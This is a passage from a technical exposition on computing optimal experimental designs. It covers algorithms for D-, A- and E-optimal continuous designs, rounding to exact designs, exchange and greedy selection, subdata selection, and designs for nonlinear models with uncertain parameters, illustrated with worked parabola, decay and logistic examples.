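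The D-optimal design attains the limit. By the equivalence theorem, the ellipsoid zᵀM⁻¹z ≤ p contains every candidate, and the limit it gives is exactly det M, so it is the smallest ellipsoid that contains them all. The settings that the design uses lie on its surface. For a straight line, the candidates (1, x) form a vertical segment from (1, −1) to (1, 1). The smallest ellipse is the circle of radius √2, which touches the segment only at its two ends.

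This is why computer scientists who need to enclose a cloud of points have worked on the same calculation. A closely related problem is finding the John ellipsoid, the largest ellipsoid inside a symmetric polytope. *Beyond Averaging in John Ellipsoid Approximation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual accuracy requirement for it, max d(x) ≤ (1 + ε)p, is the same condition designers use to stop a D-optimal search.

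### Adding effort where prediction is worst

Valerii Fedorov and Henry Wynn developed the first algorithms for continuous designs. They start from any design with an invertible M and repeat one step:

1. Compute d(x) at every candidate and find the largest value, d.
2. Stop if d is close enough to p.
3. Move a share α of the effort to that candidate, multiplying all the existing weights by 1 − α.

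Fedorov chose the share that raises the determinant most, α = (d − p)/(p(d − 1)). Wynn used a sequence of shares that shrinks towards zero, such as 1/(k + 1) at step k. With 1/(k + 1), the algorithm amounts to taking each new measurement where the prediction from the data so far is least certain.

This is the Frank–Wolfe method from optimisation, which replaces the objective with a linear approximation and moves towards the corner of the allowed region where the approximation is best. Here each corner is a design with all its effort on one setting. Computing the variances takes about Np² multiplications per step, or one million for 10,000 candidates and 10 parameters. Updating M⁻¹ after one setting gains weight takes only about p² multiplications.

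The difficulty with the basic method is the number of steps it needs. In Li and colleagues' comparison, it takes on the order of p/ε steps to reach max d(x) ≤ (1 + ε)p, so ten times the accuracy takes about ten times as many steps. One reason is that each step only multiplies the weight of a poor setting in the starting design by 1 − α, so that weight never reaches zero.

Corwin Atwood's 1973 modification also allows steps that take effort away from a setting. Zhao (2023) proved in *New Analysis of An Away-Step Frank-Wolfe Method for Minimizing Logarithmically-Homogeneous Barriers* that the error of this version shrinks at least geometrically from the start. Earlier researchers had seen this in computations but had proved it only near the optimum. The rate depends on the problem, and convergence can be slow when the optimum is close to a design with fewer settings.

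Another remedy, due to Dankmar Böhning, moves effort directly from the used setting with the smallest d(x) to the candidate with the largest. One such exchange can remove a setting entirely. But Harman and colleagues explain that this method recomputes all the variances after every exchange, which is slow with many candidates. Their algorithm computes the variances once, selects a batch of promising pairs and makes the exchanges in random order. In their tests, it matched or beat the competing methods on nearly all problems.

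### Updating every weight at once

The multiplicative algorithm multiplies each weight by its setting's prediction variance over p:

wᵢ ← wᵢ d(xᵢ)/p.

The new weights sum to one without any correction, because the variances average to p. Settings with above-average variance gain effort and the others lose it. For the parabola, start with equal weights on −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1:

| Setting | Weight at start | Variance at start | Weight after one step | Variance after one step |
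|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.200 each | 4.43 | 0.295 each | 3.20 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.200 each | 1.86 | 0.124 each | 2.28 |
| 0 | 0.200 | 2.43 | 0.162 | 3.36 |

At the start, the bound guarantees an efficiency of at least 3/4.43, or 68%, and the true efficiency is 84%. After one step, the bound guarantees at least 89% and the true efficiency is 93%. A Fedorov step from the same start, which takes about as much computation, moves 14% of the effort to one of the ends and reaches an efficiency of only 86%.

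A second multiplicative step raises the true efficiency to 94% but lowers the bound to 86%, because the variance at 0 has risen to 3.51. The determinant never falls from one step to the next, so the earlier bound of 89% still holds for the later design. After eleven steps the bound passes 99%.

The general update multiplies each weight by a power, between 0 and 1, of the criterion's derivative with respect to that weight, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Yu (2009), in *Monotonic convergence of a general algorithm for computing optimal designs*, proved that this update never makes the design worse for a broad class of criteria, and confirmed D. M. Titterington's 1978 conjecture. *An Optimization Perspective on the Monotonicity of the Multiplicative Algorithm* (Zhao, 2025) gives a shorter proof based on a matrix form of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the experiments of *Computing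 Optimal Experimental Designs via Interior Point Method* (2010), the method appeared not to converge for criteria in Kiefer's family with an exponent below −1, the range between A- and E-optimality.

The speed depends on how quickly weight leaves the settings that should end up with none. Near the optimum, the variance at ±0.5 is 2.16, so each step multiplies the weight there by 2.16/3, or 0.72, and seven steps cut it by a factor of ten. With candidates 0.01 apart, the variance at 0.01 is 2.99955, and the same reduction there takes about 15,000 steps. Measuring at 0.01 instead of 0 barely lowers the determinant, so the design is good long before the weights have settled.

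Subtracting 1 from every variance and from p keeps the weights summing to one and lowers the factor at ±0.5 from 0.72 to 0.58. *Strict Monotonicity and Convergence Rate of Titterington's Algorithm for Computing D-optimal Designs* (Yu, 2010) derives a formula for the convergence rate that explains why such modifications are usually faster. *D-optimal designs via a cocktail algorithm* (Yu, 2009) combines the multiplicative update with exchanges between settings, and its algorithm stops when max d(x)/p is at most 1 + ε.

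Many recent fast algorithms for the John ellipsoid use the same multiplicative update but return the average of the designs from all steps. Li and colleagues show that averaging slows convergence. On a small example, they prove that the error of the average falls only in proportion to 1/T after T steps, while the error of the latest design falls geometrically. In the parabola example, the weight at 0.5 adds up to about 0.71 over all the steps, so the average of the first hundred designs still has 0.7% of the effort there, about as much as the design after eleven steps.

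To finish faster, they also propose switching to Newton's method once an algorithm has found the settings that have nonzero weight. The remaining problem is then small and smooth, and Newton's method needs only about log log(1/ε) steps, each requiring on the order of p² evaluations of all the variances. Their result assumes that the optimal design is unique and otherwise well behaved. For badly conditioned problems, the number of steps needed to find the right settings is still unknown.

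### General-purpose solvers

Standard optimisation software can also solve the problem once it is rewritten in a suitable form. For the A criterion, the rewriting adds a variable uₖ for each parameter k. Let eₖ be the vector with a 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. If M is invertible, the block matrix with rows (M, eₖ) and (eₖᵀ, uₖ) has no negative eigenvalue exactly when uₖ is at least the variance of parameter k. Minimising the sum of the uₖ under these constraints is a semidefinite program. The D criterion gives a similar program whose objective is a determinant.

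Second-order cone programs use a simpler type of constraint, a limit on the length of a vector. For example, we can estimate a single combination cᵀθ by a sum of the average measurements at each setting, weighted by coefficients aᵢ. The estimate is unbiased if Σ aᵢf(xᵢ) = c, and its variance is Σ aᵢ²/wᵢ. To minimise the variance over both a and w, we give each term aᵢ²/wᵢ an upper bound tᵢ and minimise Σ tᵢ. These bounds can be written as aᵢ² ≤ tᵢwᵢ, which are second-order cone constraints, so we can solve the problem without inverting M.

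For a single combination, the problem simplifies further to a linear program. The best weights are proportional to |aᵢ| and the variance is then (Σ|aᵢ|)², so we only need to find the coefficients with the smallest Σ|aᵢ|. For the slope of the parabola, these coefficients are −1/2 at x = −1 and 1/2 at x = 1, so half the measurements go at each end and the variance is 1. *Computing Optimal Designs of multiresponse Experiments reduces to Second-Order Cone Programming* (2009) extends the cone formulation to experiments in which one measurement returns several numbers.

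These solvers reach high accuracy but scale badly. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, an interior-point method takes on the order of √N steps, and each step solves a system that takes about N³ operations, or 10¹² for 10,000 candidates. Their advantage is that the experimenter can add linear constraints on the weights, such as separate limits on the money, time and labour that a plan uses. Zhao's away-step method also handles such limits.

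*Removal of Redundant Candidate Points for the Exact D-Optimal Design Problem* (Harman and Rosa, 2025) reports that, for the plain problem, existing algorithms can find an optimal continuous design to nearly perfect numerical precision for most practical problems with up to several million candidates. Two programs may return different weights for the same problem and both be correct, because the D-optimal M is unique but several sets of weights can produce it. A comparison of their results should therefore use M, not the weights.

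### Signs that the calculation has failed

A singular or nearly singular information matrix produces enormous prediction variances, an efficiency bound near zero or an error message from the software. The cause may be the candidate settings. For example, if the only available settings for a parabola are −1 and 1, they can't determine its three coefficients, so the experimenter has to add settings or drop a parameter. If the candidates are adequate, the starting design may contain fewer than p independent feature vectors. The multiplicative algorithm needs a positive starting weight at every candidate, because a weight of zero stays zero.

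Poor scaling can also make M look singular to a computer. If x runs from 0 to 5,000, the entries of M for a parabola range from 1 to more than 10¹⁴. Rescaling x to run from −1 to 1 fixes this without changing the D-optimal allocation.

Sometimes the best design has a singular matrix M, as it does for the slope of the parabola. If the search starts from equal weights on −1, 0 and 1, the derivative of the criterion is zero at x = 0, so a single multiplicative step removes that setting and leaves half the effort at each end. This is the best design, but the next step fails because it needs the inverse of M, which doesn't exist. Zhao's 2025 paper discusses this weakness of the multiplicative algorithm under the c criterion. A linear program avoids it.

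The test does not detect a grid that is too coarse, because it checks only the grid points. Suppose the model is a cubic, with four parameters, and the only settings allowed are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The best design on this grid puts a quarter of the measurements at each of −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. The variance d(x) is 4 at these settings and 3.78 at 0, so the design passes. Between the grid points, d(x) rises to 4.15 near ±0.38, because the best interior settings are ±0.447. The design's efficiency over the whole interval is therefore at least 4/4.15, or 96%, and its true value is 99%.

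The remedy is to compute d(x) on a much finer grid than the one used for the search, add the settings where d(x) is above p, and solve again. *An adaptive discretization algorithm for locally optimal experimental design with constraints* (2026) develops this type of refinement for constrained problems. *Efficient computational algorithms for approximate optimal designs* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, the discrete answer converges to the optimum for the continuous range as the candidate settings become denser.

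### Limits on individual weights, and other kinds of noise

The theorem assumes that the experimenter can put any share of the effort on any setting. This assumption fails when each candidate is a particular patient, field or record that can be measured only once. With n measurements in total, no weight can then exceed 1/n.

The proof changes in one place. Among designs with weights capped at 1/n, Σ w′ᵢd(xᵢ) is largest when the n candidates with the largest variances each get weight 1/n. A capped design is therefore D-optimal when there is a threshold s such that candidates with full weight have d(x) ≥ s, those with no weight have d(x) ≤ s, and those in between have d(x) = s. The efficiency bound now uses the average of the n largest variances instead of the single largest.

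As an example, suppose each of the points −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 can be measured at most once, and the budget covers four measurements. The best weights are 1/4 at −1, 0 and 1, and 1/8 at −0.5 and 0.5. The prediction variance is 3.74 at the ends, 2.59 in the middle and 1.93 at ±0.5, so the threshold is 1.93. The ordinary test would reject this design because 3.74 is larger than 3, but the ends already have the maximum weight of 1/4.

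Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Subdata Selection*, use a theorem of this kind to choose which records to analyse from a data set too large to process in full, or which ones to pay someone to label. Their algorithm moves candidates among three groups (no weight, partial weight and full weight) until the threshold condition holds. The capped optimum is at least as good as any real subset, so it is also a benchmark for subsets chosen by other methods. In their tests with large data sets, the subsets they derived from the capped optimum had efficiencies of at least 99.9%.

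When measurements are correlated, the information from each one depends on which others the experimenter takes. Pázman, Hainy and Müller (2021), in *A convex approach to optimum design of experiments with correlated observations*, make the design problem convex by adding artificial noise to the model, ranging from none at a setting with full weight 1/n to an infinite amount at a setting with no weight. If the scale of this noise is below the smallest eigenvalue of the errors' covariance matrix, the criterion is concave in the weights. They then solve a sequence of linear programs, each of which gives an upper limit on what any design could achieve, and stop when the best design found is close to that limit.

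Noise that varies from setting to setting is easier to handle, because dividing f(x) by the standard deviation of the noise at x restores the original problem, and the theorem applies to the new features. *Optimal Experimental Design for the Polynomial Maximization Method* (Zabolotnii, 2026) does something similar for errors that have the same variance everywhere but a different shape at each dose, using an estimator that exploits the shape. When the shapes were known, the new design for a parabola improved A-efficiency by 4.7% and D-efficiency by 0.1%. When the shapes had to be estimated from a pilot experiment, the standard design's mean squared error divided by the new design's ranged from 0.89 to 1.08, so the new design was sometimes worse.

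## Turn the allocation into a fixed number of measurements

The D-optimal design for a parabola puts a third of the measurements at each of −1, 0 and 1, but ten measurements can't be divided equally among three settings. The convexity that made the continuous problem easy doesn't help when the counts must be whole numbers, because the average of two exact designs is usually not an exact design.

There are usually too many exact designs to compare them all. Ten measurements at settings spaced 0.1 apart between −1 and 1 allow about 30 million designs, and twenty measurements on a grid of 10,000 settings allow more than 10⁶¹. Yang and colleagues prove that finding the D-optimal subset of a given size is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

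The best design for a particular number of measurements can be hard to find, as the pan balance shows. Eight objects in eight weighings have a perfect table of pans, but for more than two objects in as many weighings, such a table can exist only if the number of objects is a multiple of four. For 198 objects in 198 weighings, *An exact compression-and-lifting procedure and D-optimal designs of orders 198 and 170* (2026) gives a table whose determinant reaches the known upper limit. Whether any table for 270 objects in 270 weighings reaches the limit is an open question, and *Network-Enhanced Search* (2026) estimates that its method would need about ten billion thread-hours of computing to find the first one.

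Most experimenters only need a design close to the best and a way to tell how close it is. They can judge this by comparing their design with the continuous optimum, which no exact design can beat.

### Ten measurements of a parabola

Let a, b and c be the shares of the measurements at −1, 0 and 1. Then det M = 4abc and tr M⁻¹ = (1/a + 1/c)/2 + 2/b. For each criterion, the table compares four ways to split ten measurements against the continuous optimum.

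| Measurements at −1, 0, 1 | D-efficiency | tr M⁻¹ | A-efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 3 | 99.1% | 8.33 | 96.0% |
| 4, 3, 3 | 99.1% | 9.58 | 83.5% |
| 3, 5, 2 | 93.2% | 8.17 | 98.0% |
| 2, 6, 2 | 86.5% | 8.33 | 96.0% |

Under D-optimality, the extra measurement can go to any of the settings equally well, so the experimenter can use another criterion to choose. The middle setting is clearly best under A-optimality.

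The A-optimal shares are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which for ten measurements means 2.5, 5 and 2.5. The best whole-number split is 3, 5, 2. Moving one measurement from the middle to the end with two would give 3, 4, 3, which lowers the ends' part of the trace by 0.83 but raises the middle's part by 1. Because the trace is convex, averaging the 3, 5, 2 design with its mirror image would improve it, but the average needs 2.5 measurements at each end.

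Moving the lopsided design's five middle measurements to about −0.026 lowers the trace from 8.167 to 8.156. An exact optimum can therefore use settings that the continuous optimum does not. *Exact A-optimal designs for quadratic regression* (Chang and Yeh, 1998) gives the best exact designs for this model for every n except those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, including 10. For those it offers only conjectures. The missing proof hardly matters here, since no design can have a trace below 8.

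### Rounding with a guarantee

Multiplying each weight by n and rounding to the nearest whole number often gives counts that don't add up to n. Rounding down and giving the leftover measurements to the settings with the largest fractional parts fixes the total, but a larger budget can then mean fewer measurements at some setting. An experimenter who had already taken the first n measurements would have one too many there.

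Pukelsheim and Rieder (1992), in *Efficient rounding of approximate designs*, solved the problem with a method that John Quincy Adams had proposed for sharing out seats in Congress. For a continuous design with l settings, it works as follows:

1. Multiply each weight by n − l/2 and round up.
2. If the total is too small, add a measurement where nᵢ/wᵢ is smallest, and repeat until the total is n.
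3. If the total is too large, remove a measurement where (nᵢ − 1)/wᵢ is largest, and repeat.

If every setting gets at least a fraction r of its ideal share, the exact design's information matrix is at least r times the ideal one in the Loewner ordering. Its efficiency is then at least r under D, A, E and every other criterion that respects this ordering and doubles when the information doubles. The Adams method makes r as large as possible. It rounds each νwᵢ up to an integer nᵢ for some multiplier ν, so nᵢ is at least νwᵢ and at most νwᵢ + 1. Summing the upper limits over the l settings gives n ≤ ν + l, so r is at least 1 − l/n and the efficiency loss is at most l/n.

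For the A-optimal parabola design, the first step gives 3, 5 and 3 measurements, one too many in total. All three settings tie for removal, so the method allows 3, 4, 3 as well as 3, 5, 2 and 2, 5, 3. It guarantees an A-efficiency of at least 80% for each, but the true value is 96% for 3, 4, 3 and 98% for the other two. Computing the criterion for each tied option takes almost no work and shows which is best.

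The loss usually shrinks faster than l/n suggests. For polynomials under D, Pukelsheim and Rieder find that it is at most 0.135(p/n)², or 1.2% for three parameters and ten measurements. But under criteria such as G, which depend on a single worst case, the loss can be proportional to 1/n. With six measurements of a straight line, three at each end, the largest prediction variance is σ²/3. A seventh measurement at either end doesn't reduce it, because the other end still has three. Placing the seventh in the middle lowers it to 0.31σ², but this rounding method never adds a setting. The method also needs at least as many measurements as the continuous design has settings, and *Ascent with Quadratic Assistance for the Construction of Exact Experimental Designs* (2018) notes that this can rule it out.

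Ordinary rounding can fail when a design has many small weights. *Approximate theory-aided robust efficient factorial fractions under baseline parametrization* (2014) gives an example with five two-level factors and one three-level factor, where rounding produces a singular information matrix for every n up to 32. Yeh and Zhou recall that the statistician George Box never accepted continuous designs, and that critics objected to rounding because it can delete settings with small weights.

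When several continuous designs share the optimal M, one with fewer settings is better for rounding because l is smaller. Harman (2023) shows that these designs form a polytope whose corners are designs with few settings, and that these corner designs are already exact in many common models with several factors.

### Swapping one measurement for another

Fedorov's exchange algorithm improves an exact design directly. It starts from any n measurements, tries replacing each with every candidate, makes the best swap and repeats until no swap helps. Let M be the sum of the n blocks, d(x) the prediction variance computed from it, and d(x, z) = f(x)ᵀM⁻¹f(z). Replacing a measurement at x with one at z multiplies the determinant by

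(1 + d(z))(1 − d(x)) + d(x, z)².

For the parabola with 4, 4 and 2 measurements at −1, 0 and 1, moving one measurement from −1 to 1 multiplies the determinant of the information matrix by 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 and gives the 3, 4, 3 design.

With N candidates, each round evaluates about nN swaps. Huan and colleagues describe faster versions that accept any improving swap as soon as they find it, or try removing only the measurements where the prediction variance is lowest. Coordinate exchange changes one factor of one measurement at a time and needs no list of candidates.

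The algorithm can stop at a design that no single swap improves, even though a better design exists. For D, Lau and Zhou (2020), in *A Local Search Framework for Experimental Design*, prove that such a design has at least (n − p − 1)/n of the best D value, even if each candidate can be used only once. That is 89% with 10 parameters and 100 measurements, but 22.5% with 30 parameters and 40 measurements. For A, the stopping point can be arbitrarily bad on some problems. Lau and Zhou show that this cannot happen when some nearly optimal design has eigenvalues of similar size and n is large enough.

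For the E criterion, plain exchange can fail even then. If two eigenvalues tie for smallest, adding one measurement can't raise both, so the algorithm finds no improving swap. Lau and Zhou's version uses a smoothed criterion that improves when any of the small eigenvalues increases.

Starting the exchanges from a good design also helps. The R package in *cvxoptdes* (2026) starts them from the continuous optimum and reports how efficient the final design is relative to that optimum. For a car engine experiment with 20 measurements, the package found the same design that a textbook had already published.

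### Integer programming and annealing

Branch and bound can prove that an exact design is the best. It splits the designs into groups, for example those with at most three measurements at −1 and those with at least four, and solves the continuous problem under each group's limits. The score of that solution is an upper limit for every exact design in the group, so the algorithm discards the group if it has already found a design that scores higher. *Boscia.jl* (2025) presents software that works this way, with experimental design as one of its examples. Other solvers rewrite the problem as a second-order cone program with whole-number variables.

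Ahipaşaoğlu, Cipolla and Gondzio (2025), in *A column generation approach to exact experimental design*, tested such software on random problems with 30 parameters, 100 to 500 candidates and 30, 35 or 40 measurements. The problems with 30 measurements were by far the hardest, and the solving time rose quickly with the number of candidates. Their own method solves the continuous problem, keeps only the settings with positive weight, and runs exchanges among those. They prove that this has the same quality guarantee as exchanges among all the candidates, and on large problems it was faster than branch and bound and found better designs. Restricting the settings can make the design slightly worse, as in the parabola example, where it rules out the setting at −0.026.

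Integer programming becomes impractical on smaller problems when the model is complicated. In *Optimal allocation of trials to sub-regions in crop variety testing* (2026), it works only for a very small number of plant varieties, and larger trials need heuristics.

Simulated annealing is a heuristic that makes random changes to a design. It always accepts improvements and accepts a worse design with a probability that falls over time, so it can leave designs where exchange would stop. Yeh and Zhou start it from the continuous optimum. In one of their examples, it is unclear how to round weights of 0.2493, 0.2465, 0.1033, 0.1517 and 0.2492 to ten measurements. The Adams method gives 3, 2, 1, 2 and 2, but the first setting gets its third measurement only because its weight is 0.0001 larger than the last one's. The Adams method guarantees 80% efficiency here, and a search may find a better design.

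### Choosing from a list, one at a time

Greedy selection starts with nothing and repeatedly adds the candidate that improves the criterion most. Suppose there is a prior, so that M has an inverse before the first measurement. Adding a measurement at x then raises log det M by

log(1 + f(x)ᵀM⁻¹f(x)).

Each measurement lowers the prediction variance at x or leaves it unchanged, so a candidate can never add more later than it would have added earlier. A set function with these diminishing returns is called submodular.

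The property limits how far greedy selection can fall behind. Suppose the best set of n measurements would gain G and the greedy set has gained g so far. Adding the whole best set to the greedy set would bring the gain to at least G. By diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of its members separately sum to at least G − g, so at least one of them would add (G − g)/n or more. Greedy selection picks the measurement with the largest gain, so each step closes at least 1/n of the remaining gap. After n steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of G, which is less than 1/e, or 37%. Greedy selection therefore reaches at least 63% of the best gain, and Huan and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more for submodular functions in general.

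The 63% guarantee applies to the logarithm of the variance reduction. If the best set shrinks the variances 100-fold on average (taking the geometric mean), greedy selection is guaranteed to shrink them at least 18-fold. It often does much better, and exchanges can improve its result further.

The same property saves computing time. A candidate's gain from an earlier step is an upper limit on its gain now, so the program needs to recompute gains only for candidates whose earlier gain is higher than the best gain recomputed so far in the current step.

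The trace criterion does not always have diminishing returns. Suppose two unknowns have independent priors with variances 1 and 2, and an instrument measures their sum with almost no noise. On its own, this measurement lowers the total variance by 5/3. If another instrument has already measured the first unknown exactly, the sum reveals the second and lowers the total variance by 2, a larger reduction.

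Greedy selection still has a guarantee if submodularity fails only mildly. The submodularity ratio γ is the sum of the candidates' separate gains divided by their joint gain, minimized over all sets of candidates and all starting points. Greedy selection reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best gain. For the two instruments, the separate gains are 1 and 5/3 and the joint gain is 3, so γ is 8/9 and the guarantee is 59%. Huan and colleagues cite work that bounds γ for the Bayesian A criterion.

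### Sensors and shared noise

Greedy selection is often used to place a fixed number of sensors among a list of possible sites. Expected information gain, the average reduction in entropy about the unknown, also has diminishing returns if the sensors' errors are independent, whatever the distributions.

When errors are correlated, a measurement can be more useful alongside another than on its own. Suppose a second sensor picks up only the background vibration that disturbs the first. The second sensor is useless alone, so greedy selection would never choose it first, but together with the first sensor it lets the experimenter subtract the vibration.

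With correlated errors, the information matrix is FᵀC⁻¹F, where the rows of F are the feature vectors and C is the covariance matrix of the errors. If two measurements of the same quantity each have error variance σ² and their errors have correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. At ρ = 0.8 that is 0.9σ², so the second measurement adds little. The same correlation helps when estimating the difference between two quantities, because the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ).

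A greedy method by Brimkulov and colleagues adds the site with the largest ratio of prediction variance to error variance, using the correlations to compute both. Pázman and colleagues call it surprisingly efficient, though it has little theoretical support. Their convex method gives an upper limit for judging such designs.

The assumed correlations may be wrong. Dette, Pepelyshev and Zhigljavsky (2013), in *Optimal design for linear models with correlated observations*, estimate a mean from six measurements whose correlation falls with distance t as exp(−λt²). Weighted least squares gives a variance of 0.382 if the experimenter uses the true λ of 2. If they assume λ = 1, the variance is 0.528, which is worse than the 0.433 from ordinary least squares, which uses no weights.

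### Unequal costs

If a measurement at x costs c(x), dividing f(x) by √c(x) turns the continuous problem into one about shares of the budget. Suppose the parabola can be measured only at −1, 0 and 1, and a measurement costs four units in the middle and one at each end. The D-optimal plan spends a third of the budget at each setting, so with 30 units it would take 10, 2.5 and 10 measurements. The exact plans 9, 3, 9 and 11, 2, 11 both cost 30 units. The products of their counts are 243 and 242, compared with 250 for the ideal, so either plan will do.

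*Single and multi-objective optimal designs for group testing experiments* (2025) applies rounding to disease screening, where a laboratory pools samples from several people and must choose the pool sizes. Its single-criterion designs had efficiencies above 96%. Designs for small samples or budgets often used pool sizes that were not in the continuous optimum.

Greedy selection needs more care when measurements differ in cost. Suppose the budget is 10, one sensor costs 1 and gains 2, and another costs 10 and gains 10. Picking by gain per unit of cost takes the first sensor, which leaves too little for the second. Picking by gain alone can choose one expensive sensor when ten cheap ones would together gain more. Running both methods and keeping the better result guarantees about 32% of the best possible gain for a submodular criterion. Starting from every possible set of three sensors and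 completing each one greedily restores the 63% guarantee, but takes far longer.

Lau and Zhou's randomised rounding handles several budgets at once. It repeatedly swaps measurements at random, favouring settings with large weights in the continuous solution. When there are many parameters, the resulting design has a high probability of coming within a small factor of the optimum while approximately keeping to each budget. The theorem requires every budget to cover at least 400p of the most expensive measurements, so it does not cover small experiments.

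### Selecting records from a large dataset

Yang and colleagues turn their capped continuous optimum into a subset by keeping the n records with the largest weights. The choice uses only the features, so the labels can be collected later.

They simulated 100 datasets of 100,000 records with ten correlated features, and selected 1,000 records from each to fit a linear model. The table gives the average efficiencies relative to the capped optimum. The right-hand column is for a harder task, in which the A criterion covers only the first five slopes.

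| Method | D, all parameters | Time (seconds) | A, five slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 41.8% | 0.0001 | 27.8% |
| Extreme values of each feature | 72.3% | 0.03 | 43.6% |
| Same, then batches of swaps | 99.7% | 0.15 | 98.9% |
| First-order algorithm for capped weights | 100% | 5.1 | 72.8% |
| Yang and colleagues' full method | 100% | 0.62 | 100% |

Under the D criterion, a random sample would need about 2,400 records to match the best 1,000. Taking the extreme values of each feature closes about half of this efficiency gap. Swapping batches of the least useful selected records for the most useful unselected ones closes nearly all of the rest. Yang and colleagues recommend this shorter method for complex models, where the full one takes longer. They warn that the bounds on efficiency may be looser for small datasets, and that records chosen for estimating parameters may not be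 the best for prediction.

### Signs of a bad exact design

An exact design can be good and still fail the equivalence test. The 3, 4, 3 design has a D-efficiency of 99%, but its prediction variance at the ends is 3.33, above the limit of 3. Efficiency relative to the continuous optimum is a more useful check. If it is low, either the search stopped too early or no design with so few measurements can do better. Running the search from several random starts helps to tell these apart, because if the final values differ, at least some of the runs stopped short of the best design.

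Computing the design for one more and one fewer measurement is also worthwhile. *Efficiencies of rounded optimal approximate designs for small samples* reports that, for some criteria, the efficiency of a rounded design can change by as much as 25% when the sample size changes by one. If the efficiency drops sharply at the planned n, the experimenter can search for a better design at that size, or else add or remove one measurement.

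## Design when the parameter values or the model are in doubt

To calculate the best times for blood samples, Pronzato had to assume values for the four parameters that the samples were meant to measure. Most nonlinear models require such a guess, because their information matrix depends on the unknown parameters. A good guess doesn't help if the model has the wrong form.

### One measurement time for a decay

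Suppose the amount of a substance starts at 1 and falls with time as e^(−θt), and each reading has noise with variance σ². The experimenter wants to know the rate θ. In a nonlinear model, the gradient of the predicted value with respect to the parameters takes the place of the features f(x). Here the gradient is −te^(−θt), so one reading at time t carries information

t²e^(−2θt)/σ².

Very early readings are close to 1 and very late ones are close to 0 whatever the rate θ is, so neither helps much in estimating it. The information is largest at t = 1/θ, when 37% of the substance is left. The best plan is therefore to take every reading at that time, but the experimenter can't calculate it without knowing θ.

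Someone who guesses θ₀ will measure at 1/θ₀. Braess and Dette (2007), in *On the number of support points of maximin and Bayesian optimal designs*, give the formula for the resulting loss. With r = θ/θ₀, the efficiency is

r²e^(2−2r).

Suppose an experimenter measures an exponential decay once, with constant noise and a known starting value, at the time that would be best if the guessed rate were right. The measurement gives 54% of the information available at the true best time if the true rate is twice the guess, and 68% if it is half the guess. At three times the guess the figure is 16%, and at a third of the guess it is 42%. Guessing too low is worse than guessing too high by the same factor, because the experimenter then measures late, when little remains except noise. An experimenter who is unsure of the rate should therefore lean towards a high guess and measure early.

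Parameters that enter the model linearly cause less trouble. If an unknown background level α is added to the decay, the D-optimal plan puts half the readings at time 0 and half at 1/θ. This plan depends on θ but not on α. Efficiency, measured by the ratio of determinants, falls by the same formula.

### Two doses for a yes-or-no outcome

Logistic regression is the usual model when each measurement is a success or a failure, such as whether an insect dies at a given dose. (Researchers also use it for people's choices between two options.) If μ is the probability of success at dose x, the model is

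log(μ/(1 − μ)) = a + bx.

One trial at x adds a block μ(1 − μ)f(x)f(x)ᵀ to the information matrix, where f(x) = (1, x). The factor μ(1 − μ) is largest when success and failure are equally likely and shrinks towards zero at doses where the outcome is almost certain. Moving the doses apart helps estimate the slope, as it does for a straight line, but here it also makes each trial less informative.

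For a = 0 and b = 1, splitting the observations equally between doses −z and z gives a determinant of (zμ(1 − μ))². This is largest at z = 1.5434, where the success probabilities are 0.176 and 0.824. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, use the equivalence theorem to confirm that no other design gives a larger determinant. For other parameter values, the best doses are x = (±1.5434 − a)/b, which give the same two probabilities, provided the experimenter is free to use them.

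The table shows the D-efficiencies they report when a = 0 and the experimenter has guessed the slope b wrongly.

| True slope | Guess 0.5 (doses ±3.09) | Guess 1 (doses ±1.54) | Guess 2 (doses ±0.77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 74.5% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 57.6% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 57.6% | 100% |

If the true slope is 2 and the guess was 0.5, the success probability at the upper dose is 0.998, so nearly all the trials there succeed. The experiment then needs about 17 times as many trials as the best design. If the true slope is 0.5 and the guess was 2, it needs 2.4 times as many.

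With two explanatory variables, even the number of settings depends on the parameters. On the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1, Atkinson and Woods find a design at the four corners for coefficients (0, 1, 1) and a design at three points on the edges for (2.5, 2, 2). As a rough guide, they suggest choosing settings where the success probability is between 0.15 and 0.85.

### Allowing for an unknown parameter

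Herman Chernoff proposed in 1953 to pick one value of the parameters and find the best design for it. Statisticians call the result a locally optimal design. A common criticism, reported in *Optimal designs for nonlinear regression models with respect to non-informative priors* (Burghaus and Dette, 2013), is that such a design can be very inefficient when the guess is wrong, as both examples above show. *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (2009) follows earlier work by Ford, Torsney and Wu in defending local designs as useful when previous experiments supply a good guess. Local designs also provide a benchmark, since no design can beat the local optimum computed at the true parameter values.

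A second approach assumes only a range for the parameters and protects against the worst value in it. The design must maximise the lowest efficiency over that range, not the lowest information. In the decay example, the information at any fixed time falls as θ rises, so for a range from 1 to 10 the lowest information is always at θ = 10. Maximising the information there gives a single measurement time of 0.1, which is only 6% efficient if the true rate is 1.

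Maximising the lowest efficiency gives a much better plan. Braess and Dette calculate that it puts 55% of the readings at time 0.14 and 45% at 0.77, which works out to an efficiency of at least 48% across the range. The best plan with a single time guarantees 29%. When the rate can be anywhere from 1 to 100, their best plan uses five times and guarantees about 30%, whereas a single time guarantees only 1.5%.

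The third approach averages the criterion over a prior distribution for the parameters. For D-optimality, the experimenter maximises the average of log det M. The problem stays concave, and the only change to the equivalence test is that the prediction variance, weighted by the information in one measurement, must average no more than p over the prior. For a single decay reading, the average is 2 log t − 2tE(θ) plus a constant, which is largest at t = 1/E(θ). With a uniform prior from 1 to 10, this time is 0.18. Measuring only at this time passes the test, so it is the best plan overall.

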